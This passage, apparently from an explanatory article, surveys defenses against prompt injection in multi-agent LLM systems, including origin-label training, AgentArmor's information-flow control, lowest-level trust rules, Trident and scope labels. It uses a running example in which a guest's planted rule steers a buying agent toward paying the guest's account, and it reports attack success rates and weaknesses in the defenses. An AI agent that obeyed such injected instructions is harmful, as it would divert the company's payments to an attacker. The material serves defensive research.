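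Ordinary training accounts for most of the improvement on this model. The origin parts mattered more on Mistral-7B, where PI-Attack succeeded 17.8% of the time with ordinary training alone and 0.03% of the time with the origin parts added. They also helped against an attacker with full access to the Llama model. One such attack succeeded 48.4% of the time against the original model, 19.7% after ordinary training and 1.6% with the origin parts. When Zhang and colleagues switched off the B term in the finished Llama model, success rates rose to between 68% and 90%, far higher than for the original, so the model had come to rely on that term.

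A weakness in the design makes these figures better than a real system could achieve. In both the training data and the test set, Zhang and colleagues labeled only the inserted attack as untrusted and treated the document around it as permitted content, so the label marked the attack exactly. Software that fetches an email can't identify which sentence is hostile, so it would have to label the whole email as untrusted, and the model would then suppress the useful parts too. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest finer categories. Their four categories also group all users together, so the contractor and the office manager would have the same number.

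### Labels that software enforces

AgentArmor doesn't rely on the model to respect a label. It checks the agent's actions from outside, using information-flow control, a method from computer security that tracks where data came from and restricts what it can influence. The check has four steps:

1. The software records the prompts, the agent's tool calls and their results.
2. It draws a graph that connects each tool call, and each value in it, to the earlier text that influenced it. Since nobody can observe this influence directly, another language model infers it.
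3. It labels known sources with an integrity level, meaning how far the system trusts them. Anything that depends on several sources gets the lowest level among them.
4. Before a tool runs, the software compares these levels with what the tool requires. If they are too low, it stops the agent.

On the AgentDojo benchmark, with models from 2024 and early 2025, AgentArmor reduced the attack success rate from 41% to 3%. When there was no attack, agents completed 72% of tasks with AgentArmor and 73% without it. CaMeL stopped every attack in the same comparison, but agents using it completed only 48% of tasks.

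The loss of one percentage point does not include runs under attack. Because AgentArmor stops the whole run when it detects a violation, the user's task usually fails as well. With GPT-4o, agents completed 48% of tasks under attack, averaged across attack types. The language model that infers the connections can also make mistakes. If a user tells the agent to follow the instructions in a file, AgentArmor by default trusts whatever the file contains.

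The lowest-level rule dates from a 1977 report by Kenneth Biba on secure computer systems. Its main benefit for shared transcripts is that an attacker can't raise a text's authority by having an agent rewrite it. In *SPA* (2026), a summary of an untrusted email is itself untrusted. *SafeFlow* (2026) copies labels along with messages between agents, and a model can't remove them by giving an explanation. *MemLineage* (2026) attaches labels to stored memory so that they persist in later sessions. Under such a rule, a copy of turn 3 in the planning agent's notes would still have only a guest's authority.

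### Authority levels in the purchasing channel

Suppose the company assigns level 2 to its owner and staff, 1 to guests and 0 to text from the web. An action inherits the lowest level among all the turns its agent has read, and a payment needs level 2:

A(action) = min A(turn), over every turn the agent has read

Assume for now that the agents' own turns count as level 2 and that the supplier quotes at turn 5 came from approved price lists. By turn 15, the buying agent has read turns 1 to 14, and one of them has level 1:

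min(2, 2, 1, 2, …, 2) = 1

The software blocks the payment to the contractor's account, but it would already have blocked the legitimate large orders at turn 7. It would also block every later payment, including those to the right supplier, because turn 3 stays in the transcript and the minimum can never rise. Even a harmless remark from the contractor would have had the same effect.

If the software leaves turn 3 out of the buying agent's segment, the minimum is 2 and legitimate payments go through again. Segmenting by label is easier than sorting by task, because the label identifies exactly which turn to remove. The buying agent still needs to find out which account to pay, from a member of staff or the supplier's record.

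Giving the agents' turns a fixed level of 2 leaves a gap, however. The planning agent reads turn 3 before it writes turn 4, so it could copy the rule and raise it from level 1 to level 2. If the agents' turns inherit the lowest level instead, turn 4 has level 1 whether or not it mentions the rule:

| What the buying agent reads | Level of agents' turns | Lowest level | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
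| Turns 1–14 | Always 2 | 1 | Refused |
| Turns 1–14 without turn 3 | Always 2 | 2 | Allowed |
| Turns 1–14 without turn 3, which the planning agent has read | Inherited | 1 | Refused |
| Turns 1–14, with turn 3 hidden from every agent | Inherited | 2 | Allowed |
| The same, but with quotes from a web page | Inherited | 0 | Refused |

With inherited levels, removing turn 3 from the buying agent's segment restores payments only if the other agents haven't read that turn either. A single web page blocks payments just as the guest does, and a buying agent that can't read web pages isn't much use.

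*Trident* (2026) describes a general problem called label creep. An agent that replans after each new piece of information would carry every label it has seen into every later action, and its task would stall within a few steps. *Kairos* (2026) similarly notes that labeling an agent's whole context taints much of its output.

One way around this is to check the important values in an action instead of everything the agent has read. *ClawMMU* (Hu, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2026) proposes software that would trace each value to its source. In the purchasing channel, the software would trace the contractor's account number to turn 3 and refuse the payment. It would allow a payment to the supplier's account on file, even with turn 3 in the transcript.

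*Kairos* describes tracing individual values through a language model as an open problem. ClawMMU would give any value it couldn't trace the lowest trust level, which is safe but might block legitimate payments. Nobody has built ClawMMU yet, so there are no results on how many attacks it would stop or how often the owner would have to step in.

*Trident* takes a different approach and limits how much untrusted text can influence the plan. One model plans but never reads that text. Another reads it and answers questions from a fixed list of possible answers, such as yes or no. Software counts the information that gets through in bits. With a budget of β bits for answers and σ bits for feedback, such as a failed query, an attacker can choose among at most

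2^(β+σ)

different courses of action. With three bits in total, that is eight. Any of the eight could be harmful, so every tool call must also satisfy a policy that an administrator wrote in advance. On a new benchmark of 45 tasks, agents completed 54% to 74% of tasks under attack, depending on the model. No tested attack succeeded when a person approved the doubtful actions. But *Trident* also trusts the user's direct instructions, and the house rule would be one of them.

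Labels could also help the company clean up afterwards. In the design by Hu and colleagues, each source has a counter that goes up when the owner withdraws that source, and anything derived from the source stores the count at the time it was derived. If the company withdrew turn 3, the software would find an outdated count on the planning agent's copy and on any later summary, and would stop trusting them. The company wouldn't have to search for every paraphrase, but it would still have to get its money back.

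### Source and scope

Suppose the warehouse employee, rather than the contractor, had posted the house rule. The signature would be valid, the role would be "user" and the authority level would be 2. If the software checked only the source, it would allow the payment to the wrong account. This is a serious objection because cross-user poisoning comes from people who are entitled to use the agent, and an outsider who steals an employee's password gets the same labels as the employee.

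The reply is that a label must record an instruction's scope as well as its source. The warehouse employee may change delivery dates but may not decide which account the company pays. A single number can't express this, since level 2 gives the employee too much power over payments and level 1 might give too little over deliveries. The labels in the purchasing channel might look like this instead:

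| Turn | Author | Subject | Whose tasks | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Guest contractor | The contractor's own deliveries | The contractor's | Until the contract ends |
| 9 | Warehouse employee | Delivery dates | Everyone's | The current order |
| 14 | Office manager | Orders and payments | Everyone's | The current order |

Before a payment, the software would check that the instruction behind each important value applies to payments, to the person the agent is serving and on the current date. Turn 3 passes this check only if its writer is allowed to set payment accounts. The contractor could still tell the agents which door to use.

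Scope also matters when nobody is attacking. The agent that Yang and colleagues tested added one user's preferred action item to somebody else's summary. A scope label could have prevented this, but a source label would not have.

Some designs already include part of this. *Harness-MU* (2026) gives every user an authority level and keeps private context apart from what the group shares. ClawMMU's labels list the tasks and sessions that may use a piece of memory, and anything derived from several pieces may be used only in the tasks and sessions listed for all of them. This prevents a summary from widening an instruction's scope, but it could cause a new form of label creep, because a summary of the whole purchasing channel would combine so many restrictions that agents could use it almost nowhere.

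Somebody also has to decide the scope. If senders chose it, the contractor would include everyone, at all times. If a model inferred it from the message, the attacker could influence the result through the wording. The safest source is probably a list of permissions that the company maintains for each account and enforces with software. In tests by Siu and colleagues, models that only read such a list still made many mistakes. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* also cautions against assuming that written policies or request filters will be enough.

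Some exceptions will be legitimate, so the system needs a way for someone to raise a turn's authority. In *PerMIT* (2026), text from an untrusted source becomes trusted only after the software displays the exact words and the user confirms them. The protection depends on that one decision, and the office manager might well approve a polite rule about small orders, particularly on a busy day. Participants in the study by Li and colleagues rarely noticed that their agents were compromised. A confirmation screen that showed the contractor's account next to the supplier's account on file would give the manager a better chance of spotting the problem.

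Scope labels can't stop a person who misuses authority they have. If the office manager is allowed to change payment accounts and posts a false one, every field in the label will be correct. Companies faced this kind of fraud long before they had agents, and many require a second person to approve a new account.
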